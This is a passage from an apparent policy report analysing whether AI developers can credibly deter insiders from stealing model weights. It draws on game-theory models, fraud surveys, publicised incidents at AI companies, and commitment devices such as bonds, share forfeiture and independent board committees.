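Punishment has this future value only if employees take it as evidence of what the developer will do next time. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, gave a reason to doubt that they should. In his example, a chain store has a branch in each of several towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can respond by starting a price war or sharing the market. A price war costs the chain more than sharing, but it might deter rivals in the remaining towns.

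In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. Rivals know this, so a price war in the second-to-last town can't keep the last rival out, and the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town. A chain that reasons perfectly therefore never starts a price war, and every rival enters.

Selten called this a paradox because the logic seems sound but sensible people would not play that way. If the same logic held for a developer, it would not prosecute even the first of twenty thieves, and all twenty would know they would not be prosecuted.

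Two 1982 papers showed that a small change in assumptions is enough to avoid this conclusion. The first, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson), assumes that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. A chain that dislikes price wars then has a reason to fight anyway, because sharing the market even once would reveal that dislike and encourage every later rival to enter.

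Even a small suspicion that a chain store enjoys price wars can deter many rivals. Suppose a rival gains as much from entering a town unopposed as it loses in a price war. If the chain faced only one rival, that rival would stay out only if it thought a price war was at least 50% likely. But if the chain faces a rival in each of a long series of towns, and they think there is a 10% chance that it enjoys price wars, they all stay out until only three towns remain.

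*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached a similar result for a chain that always loses money in a price war. Its rivals need only a slight doubt about whether it calculates or follows a rule, such as always fighting. The paper also found that a firm that expects to use its reputation often values it more and will spend more to build it.

These results depend on where the suspicion comes from. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) models a chain that may be able to commit to a plan but chooses the plan rationally, while rivals sometimes misread its choice. The chain-store paradox then returns, and every rival enters.

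The argument starts from the last town where a chain store would bind itself to fight a rival's entry. A chain that hasn't bound itself would imitate one that has until that point, so the rival there can't tell from a chain's record whether it is bound. The rival enters, and the chain would have done better not to promise a fight in that town. The same reasoning then rules out a promise in the town before. Announcing the promise doesn't help either, because rivals know they may have misread the announcement and so rely on what they think a rational chain would choose. The result may not hold if a chain can commit itself to fighting at random.

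### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

A reputation for punishing can therefore deter insiders if incidents recur, staff see how earlier ones ended, and they have some doubt about the developer's motives. They probably have that doubt, since most employees don't know how their executives would respond to a betrayal, and some founders are known for holding grudges. If Adolph and Wolfstetter are right, such a reputation could deter insiders more than a carefully written policy, which employees may see as a rational choice that the developer could abandon.

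Theft of weights meets the other two conditions poorly. With one attempt a decade, many of the staff who saw the first case will have left before the next one. The executives who decide whether to punish may also expect to be gone by then. If so, they face the drawbacks of punishing while their successors get the benefit.

Employees also can't easily tell how a developer handled a case it kept secret. In the chain-store models, everyone can see whether the chain fought a new competitor or shared the market, but a thief who resigns under a settlement looks much like any colleague who left for another job. Even if the theft becomes known, the developer can say the evidence was too weak for court. Schelling noted that people who back down look for a way to reinterpret their commitment, and a promise of "appropriate and proportional" action, like Anthropic's, is easy to reinterpret.

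A vague commitment to punish protects the developer from embarrassment but also weakens its incentive to punish. Kreps and Wilson observed that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. A developer has a strong reason to avoid leniency if a single lenient decision would destroy its reputation, but leniency does its reputation little harm if it can explain every such decision away.

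Reputation models apply much better to routine misuse than to theft. A large developer may deal with dozens of misuse cases a year, most of which call for a warning or a suspension that costs it little. Team members are likely to notice when a colleague loses access to a model, so the developer can build a reputation for firmness and use it often. But a record of punishing small breaches is weak evidence of what the developer would do after a theft, when punishing someone could cost it $30 million.

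### When investigations stop paying

A developer can also undermine its threat by not looking for breaches. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) studies this problem for the US tax authority. The authority can announce that it will audit many tax returns, but once the returns arrive, it gains by auditing only those where it expects to recover more than the audit costs. Taxpayers who know this will ignore any announcement of stricter auditing.

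In one model of tax auditing, some taxpayers are always honest and others cheat when it pays. If an audit costs $100 and catching a cheat brings in $1,000 in tax and fines, auditing returns that report a low income pays only when more than one in ten of them is false. If fewer are false, the authority stops auditing and cheating becomes safe, but if more are, it audits them all and cheating stops paying. In equilibrium, exactly one low-income return in ten is false, so some cheating always remains. If audits cost too much, the authority does none, and everyone willing to cheat does so.

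If a developer spends $5,000 investigating each alert about its own models, and catching someone who misuses a model saves $100,000, investigating pays only while at least one alert in 20 is real. Once misuse becomes so rare that fewer alerts than that are real, managers who watch their budgets will cut back on investigations, and misuse will rise again.

Harsher penalties may not reduce misuse. In the tax model, a larger fine reduces cheating because the authority keeps the money and so has more reason to audit. A developer earns nothing from a longer prison sentence. By the same logic, a longer sentence would let the developer deter people with fewer investigations, but misuse would stay at the level where investigating is just worth the effort. Using AI to search logs could reduce misuse more than a longer sentence would, because investigations that take less work are worth doing at a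 lower level of misuse.

Graetz and colleagues assume that the tax authority wants only to maximize its revenue, but a developer that fears losing control of a dangerous model may keep investigating at a loss, just as people insure their houses against fire. Their tax model also fits frequent misuse better than theft, because a developer can't learn the current rate of an offence that happens once a decade.

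### Anger, fairness and investors

This section has so far assumed that the developer's managers calmly weigh costs and benefits, but people who have just discovered a betrayal often don't. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), most participants spent their own money to punish people who had contributed little to a group project, even though they would never meet those people again. An executive who feels the same way about a thief may want to prosecute whatever the cost, most of which the company would pay.

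In the earlier example, where staff had only a 20% chance of learning the outcome, punishing would cost the developer $18 million more than it would gain. The threat would become credible if anger or outside pressure made punishing worth at least that much more to whoever makes the decision. It can also deter insiders who only suspect that their managers are vengeful. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a suspicion that the firm enjoyed fighting was enough to deter rivals from entering its market.

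However, anger is not a dependable substitute for a commitment. It may fade during the weeks lawyers spend assessing the evidence, and the decision may pass to a general counsel whose job is to limit risks to the company. Investors could push for or against punishment. A board that fears a shareholder lawsuit may want to show that it acted firmly, while investors who hope to sell their shares soon may prefer that nobody hears about the theft. There is little public evidence about which pressure AI developers face.

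Employees' sense of fairness can also protect an offender. Employees who would demand the prosecution of a colleague for selling weights to a foreign buyer might threaten to resign if the developer prosecuted another for giving documents to a journalist. Punishing the second colleague would therefore do the developer more harm than punishing the first. An insider who acts from conviction and has colleagues' support can expect more leniency than one who steals for money, even if the announced penalty is the same.

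## What organisations have done after insider incidents

The best figures on how often organisations punish the offenders they catch come from fraud cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people stole from or cheated the organisation they worked for. In each case, the investigation was complete and the examiner who reported the case was reasonably sure who was responsible. Because the fraud had already been detected and mostly proved, the figures mainly measure enforcement.

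| What the organisation did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Dismissed the offender | 68% |
| Referred the case to law enforcement | 54% |
| Filed a civil suit | 25% |
| Suspended the offender or put them on probation | 9% |
| Allowed or required the offender to resign | 8% |
| Reached a settlement | 8% |
| Gave a warning | 6% |
| Imposed no internal punishment | 4% |

An organisation could do several of these things in the same case. In 9% of cases the offender had already left. At most 84% of the remaining cases ended in dismissal or resignation, slightly below the 90% assumed in the earlier example for a developer with enough proof to dismiss someone.

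Most of the cases that didn't lead to a conviction were never referred to prosecutors. Organisations referred 54% of cases. Prosecutors declined only 14% of those referrals, and 72% ended in a guilty plea or a conviction at trial. This suggests that about 39% of all cases led to a conviction (54% × 72%), and that unreferred cases account for 46 of the remaining 61 percentage points. These estimates are rough because each percentage leaves out respondents who didn't know the answer.

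When an organisation did not refer a case, ACFE asked the examiner why. Of these examiners, 51% said that internal discipline was punishment enough, 35% cited fear of bad publicity, 20% a private settlement and 19% the cost. Only 9% cited a lack of evidence. Fear of publicity therefore played a part in about 16% of all cases, and perhaps more, since managers who feared embarrassment might have told the examiner that internal discipline was enough.

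Referrals have become less common, falling from 69% of cases in the 2008 edition to 54% in 2026. The median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive was responsible and $50,000 when an ordinary employee was, yet organisations punished owners and executives less often. They dismissed 52% of owners and executives, compared with 75% of employees, and 12% of owners and executives received no internal punishment, compared with 2% of employees. Part of this gap is unavoidable because nobody can dismiss a company's owner, but the figures are still weak grounds for relying on dismissal to deter a chief executive.

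About 14% of offenders had already faced discipline for fraud, according to Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026). Roughly two-thirds of those, or about one case in eleven overall, had faced it at the organisation they went on to defraud. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, told the magazine that many fraudsters don't see losing a job as a serious consequence, because they can find another with the same weakness to exploit. An AI developer that lets a thief resign quietly may likewise pass the risk of theft to a competitor.

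The survey probably overstates how often organisations go to the police. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, and organisations may be more willing to refer large cases. 17% of the respondents work in law enforcement, so the police already knew about their cases. If those cases all counted as referrals, the rate for the remaining cases would be about 45%.

### Incidents that security staff handled

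Another series of surveys covered computer crime specifically. *CSO*, a magazine for security managers, ran them with the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University. In the 2011 edition, which had 607 respondents, organisations handled 70% of insider incidents internally without legal action. In the 2014 edition, which had more than 500 respondents, the figure was about 75%.

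These figures are old, and the respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent American organisations in general. The surveys also counted cases where staff exposed sensitive information by accident, which would seldom justify a lawsuit. An insider who deliberately copied weights should expect a harsher response than the 75% figure suggests.

The respondents in 2014 mostly gave practical reasons for not taking legal action over computer crimes, such as too little damage, too little evidence or no identified culprit. Only around one in eight mentioned bad publicity, far fewer than in ACFE's survey. This may be because the two surveys cover different kinds of cases. When a fraud examiner describes a major theft by a known person, most of the practical obstacles no longer apply, and the remaining question is whether the organisation is willing to let the theft become public. A developer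 that has proved a theft of weights would be in the same position.

### Cases at AI companies

There are no base rates for AI developers, only individual cases that became public. The table lists seven. It leaves out the case of Linwei Ding, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, and the unauthorised changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok.

| Incident | How it came to light | Known sanction | Did the public learn who did it? |
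|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts the weights of Meta's LLaMA online (2023) | The files appear on a public forum | None | No |
| A customer's employee posts a Mistral model online (2024) | Users notice the resemblance to Mistral's other models | None | No |
| An intern allegedly sabotages training at ByteDance (2024) | An internal investigation | Dismissal, then a lawsuit | Yes |
| Xuechen Li allegedly takes secrets from xAI (2025) | xAI confronts Li after he quits | A lawsuit | Yes |
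| A Google engineer allegedly bets on confidential data (2025) | The FBI traces cryptocurrency payments | Leave and criminal charges | Yes |
| An OpenAI employee bets on confidential information (dismissal reported in 2026) | An internal investigation | Dismissal | No |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly hides a recorder at OpenAI (2026) | A security sweep finds the device | Dismissal and criminal charges | Yes |

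### Two leaks of weights

The only two cases with no known sanction are the two that involved weights. Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies but never publicly named the person responsible. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

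In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared online that performed suspiciously like models from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file to its source, but he announced no action against the employee or the customer.

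The two leaks show that a public leak of weights doesn't automatically lead to a public punishment, even when the developer appears to know where the copy came from. But we can't conclude from them that developers don't punish theft of weights. Neither leaker was an insider in the sense used here, so Meta and Mistral had no job or shares to take away. Both companies also gave away the weights of other models, which made the loss smaller and would have made a prosecution look odd. A developer that keeps all its weights secret would have much more reason to punish a leaker.

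### Lawsuits at ByteDance and xAI

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of tampering with code in the summer of 2024 to disrupt a research team's training runs. It dismissed the intern in August and informed his university and industry bodies. The company commented publicly only in October, after online posts claimed that the sabotage had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated. Chinese media reported that it sued him in November, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

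Few interns could pay 8 million yuan, so the lawsuit was probably more useful for settling who was to blame than for recovering money. The damage to the intern's career may also have been smaller than ByteDance intended, because exclusion from the profession is a weaker sanction when other researchers value the offender's work. In December, a paper on which he was the lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

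xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) makes four claims: breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, violation of California's computer-access law and fraud. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI says that Li sold about $7 million of its shares and quit three days later.

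PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reports that xAI sent Li a demand letter before suing him, and that he changed important passwords on 11 August after receiving it. The two sides met at a law firm's offices on 14 and 15 August. xAI alleges that Li handed over a handwritten admission there, with his criminal defence lawyer present, but later said he couldn't remember the new passwords. xAI sued less than two weeks after the meetings. If this account is right, the public heard about the case only because private talks failed. xAI might not have sued if Li had returned everything and cooperated.

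xAI also had a commercial reason to go to court, because it believed a competitor had benefited. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI as well. Judge Rita Lin threw out the first version of that suit in February 2026 and the second in June, this time for good, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Asking applicants about past projects is a "routine" part of hiring, she wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

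This ruling makes public punishment a little less attractive to the next developer, because suing a wealthy competitor might recover the cost of the lawsuit but suing one engineer usually won't. If courts are reluctant to hold the new employer responsible, the developer has to value deterrence enough to sue even if it loses money.

### Two responses to the same kind of misuse

OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets, which are websites where people bet on future events such as the date of a product launch. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff in an internal message. WIRED then reported the dismissal, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not revealed the employee's name or the trades.

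Polymarket, one of these sites, records bets publicly under pseudonyms, so outsiders can look for suspicious ones. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets on events at OpenAI since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

The share of offenders that OpenAI punished can't be calculated from one dismissal and 60 flagged accounts. One person can open many accounts, and some of the bettors may have been friends of employees, or strangers who guessed well, because Unusual Whales looked only for new accounts making large bets. If ten employees were behind the 60 accounts, one dismissal would mean that OpenAI caught 10% of them, whereas dividing by the number of accounts gives less than 2%. OpenAI may also have dismissed others without telling anyone, and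 nobody outside the company knows whether the person it did dismiss owned any of the flagged accounts.

Still, this is the only one of the seven cases where outsiders can estimate the number of possible offences without the developer's help. They can't do this for copied weights, because nobody keeps a public record of them.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using unpublished data on search trends to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (Grantham-Philips, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, 2026). It was the first such case against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). A US financial regulator is also seeking repayment, civil penalties and trading bans (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*).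 Spagnuolo could face years in prison, but none of these reports mentions a conviction.

Google put Spagnuolo on leave and said it was working with law enforcement and would take "appropriate action". The contrast with OpenAI's case doesn't show that Google is stricter. Google could not handle the matter quietly once prosecutors had published their complaint, and the reports don't say whether Google, Polymarket or someone else first alerted the FBI. OpenAI could choose how much to reveal, and it told its staff that it had dismissed someone but didn't name the person.

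### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI's most public response to a suspected insider was in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who was charged over a hidden recording device and has pleaded not guilty. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and says it used its own models to understand the device and work out which employee had planted it.

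The referral delayed Alfozan's dismissal. OpenAI could have dismissed him as soon as it identified him, but it coordinated the timing with the FBI and waited until 9 October, the day of his arrest. In the nine days before the dismissal, OpenAI put him on leave, cut off his network access and took back his equipment. Even so, the FBI alleges that on 5 October he entered the conference room and looked behind the television. A developer that refers a case may have to keep a suspect employed for longer than its security staff would like.

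It also loses control over the charge. Alfozan faces up to five years in prison for intercepting conversations. Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a later hearing, they said that one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. The judge, who had initially kept him in custody, then released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor.

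On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke the defendant's release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, and were due to argue the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is set for 20 January, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes call the FBI about its own employee and accept the publicity. But the usual reasons for silence were weak in this case. OpenAI had no evidence that anything had leaked, so there was no stolen copy to bargain over. Its own security team had found the device, which reflects better on the company than a theft that everyone missed. And a company that finds a sophisticated recorder in an executive meeting room has good reason to want the FBI's help before it knows who put it there. A developer that learned its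 weights had been stolen six months earlier would face a much harder choice.

### An intrusion that OpenAI kept quiet

OpenAI made the opposite choice three years earlier, when it did not tell the public or the FBI about an intrusion by an outsider. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

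According to the newspaper's sources, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security. OpenAI had no employee to punish, so the case is not evidence of whether it would discipline its staff. But it shows that a developer may regard the theft of technical information as a private matter if its customers are unaffected.

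The case also bears on whether a developer can tell its staff about an incident, as deterrence requires, without the public finding out. Here the news took about 15 months to get out. Simo's message about the prediction-market dismissal also reached a journalist, apparently within months. A developer can therefore expect some delay before what it tells employees becomes public, but two cases can't establish how long, and they exclude any messages that never leaked.

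OpenAI may have become more willing to report incidents since 2023. It is a much larger company now, and governments pay far more attention to it. But the two incidents differ so much that the different responses may not reflect a change in policy.

### Looking for a pattern

In most of the seven cases, someone other than the developer made the matter public first. Forum users posted the two sets of weights, online rumours preceded ByteDance's statement, a journalist reported OpenAI's dismissal, and prosecutors announced the charges against Google's engineer. Only xAI, by suing, and OpenAI, by referring Alfozan, took steps likely to expose a case that nobody outside the company knew about. No report describes a developer imposing a specific penalty that it had announced beforehand.

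Developers have not publicly punished only junior people, who may be easier to lose. The ByteDance case involved an intern, but Li was one of xAI's first engineers, Alfozan describes himself as an engineering lead, and Spagnuolo had worked at Google since 2014. Testing whether rank protects people from public punishment also requires knowing the rank of those who avoided it, which quiet dismissals conceal. OpenAI, for example, hasn't said how senior the employee it dismissed over the bets was. ACFE's figures are better evidence that rank protects people, but they concern dismissal, not public punishment, and cover ordinary fraud.

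The size of the loss doesn't explain the different outcomes either. OpenAI found no leak after the recorder incident, and Google probably lost little from its engineer's bets against strangers, yet both employees face prison. xAI sued over secrets that it considers extremely valuable. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model made entire models available to anyone, but led to no known punishment.

A suspected link to a foreign state looks more promising, at least for criminal cases. Prosecutors emphasised such links in the cases of Ding and Alfozan, and OpenAI decided not to call the FBI in 2023 partly because it believed there was no such link. A foreign link attracts the FBI and lets a company present itself as a victim of espionage instead of a careless employer. But neither the charges against Spagnuolo nor the lawsuits against Li and the intern involve a foreign government. Officials may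 also look harder for foreign links when the suspect is a foreign citizen, so the suspicion may partly reflect the suspect's citizenship.

Seven cases are too few to settle any of this. Four of them ended in a public lawsuit or prosecution. If four of the seven offenders shared a trait that had no influence on the outcome, the chance that they would be exactly those four is 1 in 35, or about 3%, so even a perfect match would be only moderately strong evidence. If three offenders shared such a trait, the chance that all three would be among the four is 4 in 35, or about 11%. No trait considered here matches the outcomes even that well, and trying several traits makes a coincidental match more likely.

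### The cases nobody hears about

The main problem with relying on news reports is that quiet settlements are meant to stay hidden. Public lawsuits and prosecutions almost always appear in the record, whereas a private resignation appears only if somebody talks. The record therefore makes public punishment look more common than it is, and a larger sample of reports wouldn't correct this.

Let s be the true share of identified offenders who face a public lawsuit or prosecution, and h the chance that a case handled quietly becomes known anyway. If every public case is known, the share that an outsider observes is

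observed share = s / (s + (1 − s) × h)

In five of the seven cases, the company or the authorities had identified someone who worked at the company. Four of those five cases (80%) led to public action. The table gives the true share that would produce this observed share.

| Chance that a quiet case becomes known | True share facing public action |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 29% |
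| 1% | 4% |

If outsiders had a 10% chance of learning about each quiet case, there would be about ten quiet cases, including the one they know of, alongside the four public ones. At 1%, there would be about a hundred quiet cases. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the 80% is also very uncertain because it is based on only five cases.

Insider incidents can become public by chance, as OpenAI's dispute with Apple shows. OpenAI publicly accused one of its former employees of taking device files only after Apple had sued OpenAI, and OpenAI countersued on 27 November, according to Mesazhi's *Apple pretendon se OpenAI ia vodhi të paktën 481 sekrete tregtare*, an Albanian-language news report. Without Apple's lawsuit, OpenAI might never have mentioned the employee in public.

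The cases missing from the public record can mislead researchers, but they can also help a developer. An engineer who reads about arrests and lawsuits in the news may conclude that anyone who is caught ends up in court. Undetected thefts are missing too, so the engineer may also overestimate the chance of being caught. The threat of punishment therefore probably looks more credible than it is to people who know only the public record. Experienced insiders, who are also the most likely to have access to the weights, are harder to mislead because they remember colleagues who left suddenly without an explanation.

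An anonymous survey could fill part of the gap. ACFE's figures include private settlements because ACFE doesn't ask examiners to name the offender or the victim. Security staff at AI developers could answer the same questions about their own cases. But there are so few leading developers that respondents might worry that describing what someone took would identify their employer.

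## Ways to make a threatened sanction hard to withdraw

In the earlier example, the developer settles with a proven thief because public punishment would cost it $30 million and recover only $2 million. A commitment device is an arrangement, made before any theft, that penalizes or prevents backing out of the threat in this way. Some devices make even a quiet response harsh enough to deter insiders. Others give the decision to someone who wouldn't bear the $30 million cost, or remove the secrecy that makes settling attractive.

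### Pay that a thief forfeits

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes a bond to deter police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. Recruits would pay an entrance fee, which the employer would hold. They would receive the income on it each year as extra pay and get the fee back as a pension when they retired, but would forfeit it if they were dismissed for wrongdoing. Employees would therefore have money to lose throughout their careers, and the bond would cost them nothing overall if they stayed honest.

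The less likely an employer is to catch a thief, the larger the bond has to be. An insider with a $5 million offer and a 40% chance of being found out must have more than $12.5 million at stake to be deterred. If a quiet dismissal cost the insider $13 million, instead of the $6 million in the earlier example, the expected sanction would be $5.2 million. That is more than the offer, so the insider would refrain even if the developer was certain never to call the police.

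A bond also lets a developer penalize an insider without going to court, because the developer already holds the money. An insider who wants the money back must sue, which makes the accusation public.

Employers rarely demand large bonds, however. By Becker's logic, they should rely on large penalties instead of surveillance, yet they spend heavily on catching workers who steal. William Dickens, Lawrence Katz, Kevin Lang and Lawrence Summers called this the monitoring puzzle in a 1989 article. Possible explanations include that workers can't raise the money, that the law limits penalties, and that employers might cheat. If the bond is capped, the employer has to rely on monitoring again. When a worker has $6 million at stake, deterring a $5 million theft requires a more than 83% chance of detecting and proving it.

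A developer may invent a breach to keep an employee's bond. Suppose it falsely accuses a departing engineer who has $13 million at stake. If arbitrators wrongly uphold one such accusation in ten, and each accusation costs the developer $1 million in fees and ill will, the developer gains an average of $300,000 per accusation. Engineers who foresee this will demand higher pay or work elsewhere. Those who stay will have less reason to be honest, because a bond doesn't deter people who expect to lose it anyway.

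The contract could instead send forfeited money to a charity and let an independent arbitrator decide whether a breach occurred. If the charity had the right to sue, someone outside the company would also have an interest in enforcing the forfeiture. Because the developer wouldn't receive the money, it would have no financial motive to accuse innocent people, but it would also have no financial reward for punishing real thieves.

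### Shares as a bond

Unvested shares already work like a bond, without requiring an entrance fee, but they deter less as they vest. An engineer whose $16 million grant vests evenly over four years has only $4 million left to lose after three. At a 40% chance of being caught, that is an expected loss of $1.6 million. Someone who is about to resign will lose their unvested shares anyway.

A developer could extend the sanction to departing staff by withholding some of their vested shares until two years after they leave, and cancelling those shares if an investigation finds in the meantime that the person took weights. British regulators require something similar of banks, which must defer part of senior staff's bonuses for years and be able to reduce or reclaim them for misconduct.

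Recent rulings in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, make such clauses easier to enforce. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (January 2024), the state's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold payments from former partners who had joined competitors. It did not ask whether the restriction was reasonable, because the partners remained free to compete and lost only a benefit that depended on not competing. In *LKQ v. Rutledge* (December 2024), the court extended this approach to share awards, in a case where a company sought to recover what a former plant manager had made from shares it had already delivered. Neither case involved theft, but a clause that takes shares from a thief should be easier to defend than one that takes them from someone who joined a competitor.

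An engineer in San Francisco may be able to avoid Delaware law. Section 925 of California's Labor Code lets employees who live and work in the state void a contract term that imposes another state's law, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it. California courts allow companies to cancel unvested shares when an employee leaves, but they protect pay employees have already earned, so delaying delivery of vested shares is legally riskier there. A clause that took the same sum for every breach would also be open to challenge under the rule against contractual penalties.

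California also restricts the cash bonds that employers can demand from employees. An employer can generally demand one only from an employee entrusted with property of equivalent value, and must keep the money in an account that requires both their signatures for withdrawals. A developer could argue that it meets the first condition because model weights are worth more than any bond. But a thief who refused to sign would force the developer to go to court, which the bond was meant to avoid.

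Forfeiture doesn't stop a thief from bargaining over a stolen copy. The thief can demand the shares in exchange for not publishing the weights, and a board that wants to settle can agree to release them. To prevent this, the share plan would have to require an outside trustee's consent to any waiver. A buyer can also compensate the thief for the risk of forfeiture. At a 40% chance of being caught, a $13 million bond adds $5.2 million to the price of the weights. That might deter a start-up, but a government that wants a frontier model could easily pay it.

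### OpenAI's threat to vested shares

OpenAI once had a forfeiture clause far harsher than most, although its purpose was to prevent criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left without signing, said the equity at stake made up most of his family's wealth.

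Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. He also said he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or keep them from selling it. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

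According to Altman, OpenAI never carried out the threat, yet former staff had taken it seriously enough to sign. This suggests that a contractual threat to someone's wealth can influence behaviour even if it has never been enforced. But OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public. The company needed to keep hiring researchers, many of whom sympathised with the people it was threatening.

A company would probably find it easier to keep a forfeiture clause limited to theft, because few employees want the right to take weights home. For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence about theft. But it does give AI researchers reason to distrust any forfeiture clause that lets the company decide what counts as a breach, so a developer that wants staff to accept a forfeiture clause should define the forbidden acts narrowly.

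### Handing the decision to someone else

A developer can also leave the decision to punish to someone with different incentives. Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* (1989) analyses this using the example of the tax authority that announces audits and then finds them not worth doing. It shows that a government unable to commit itself to an audit policy can do as well as one that can, if it delegates audits to an agent whose pay depends on easily observed totals, such as tax revenue and the cost of audits. The agent carries out the audits because the contract makes them worthwhile, even when the government would no longer choose to.

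In the earlier misuse example, a developer that spent $5,000 investigating each alert stopped once fewer than one in 20 was real. If it hires an outside firm that pays its own costs and receives $250,000 for each confirmed case, the firm will keep investigating until fewer than one alert in 50 is real, and misuse will settle at a lower level. The fee also gives the firm a reason to confirm doubtful cases, so someone else would have to check its findings.

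Delegating enforcement to an outside firm makes a threatened sanction more credible only if staff believe the firm's contract will stay in force. If managers can quietly tell the firm to drop a case and still pay it, delegation adds no credibility.

A developer could have a board committee, rather than managers, decide cases of weight theft. The committee's charter might require the head of security to report any suspected copying of weights directly to it within a day. The committee would hire an investigator, decide whether the evidence meets a standard set in advance, and impose the sanction set by the policy. The chief executive could give evidence but not overrule the committee. This would help most when managers want to protect a valued researcher or hide their own failure to secure the weights.

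Developers may soon have committees that could take on this role. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the independent committee that will oversee the teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee's task is to check how companies control their models, but a developer could extend it to cover staff discipline.

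Formal independence may not be enough to stop directors from withdrawing a sanction, because they owe duties to the company and share its interest in avoiding bad publicity. They can also give way under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

The chipmaker Nvidia reversed itself almost as quickly in November 2026, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO just days after rejecting*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had reportedly lost the post after admitting to an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The board rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him days later, apparently at Trump's request. Nvidia's shares reportedly closed more than 31% higher that day.

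Trump cited the stock market's reaction to Huang's removal as a leading reason for intervening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, dismissing Chinese espionage, adds to counterintelligence concerns* (2026). A preliminary government review had found no conclusive evidence that Huang passed valuable information to the woman. Neither Altman nor Huang was accused of stealing weights, and an ordinary engineer couldn't count on support from a president or a whole workforce. The two cases mainly suggest that a committee would be least reliable against the most senior insiders.

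When an outside law firm investigates for a developer, the developer is usually its client and can keep the report confidential. The firm takes over the fact-finding, but managers can still choose not to act on the findings. The developer could instead instruct the firm in advance to send its report to the committee and the outside auditor at the same time as to management.

### Referring the case early

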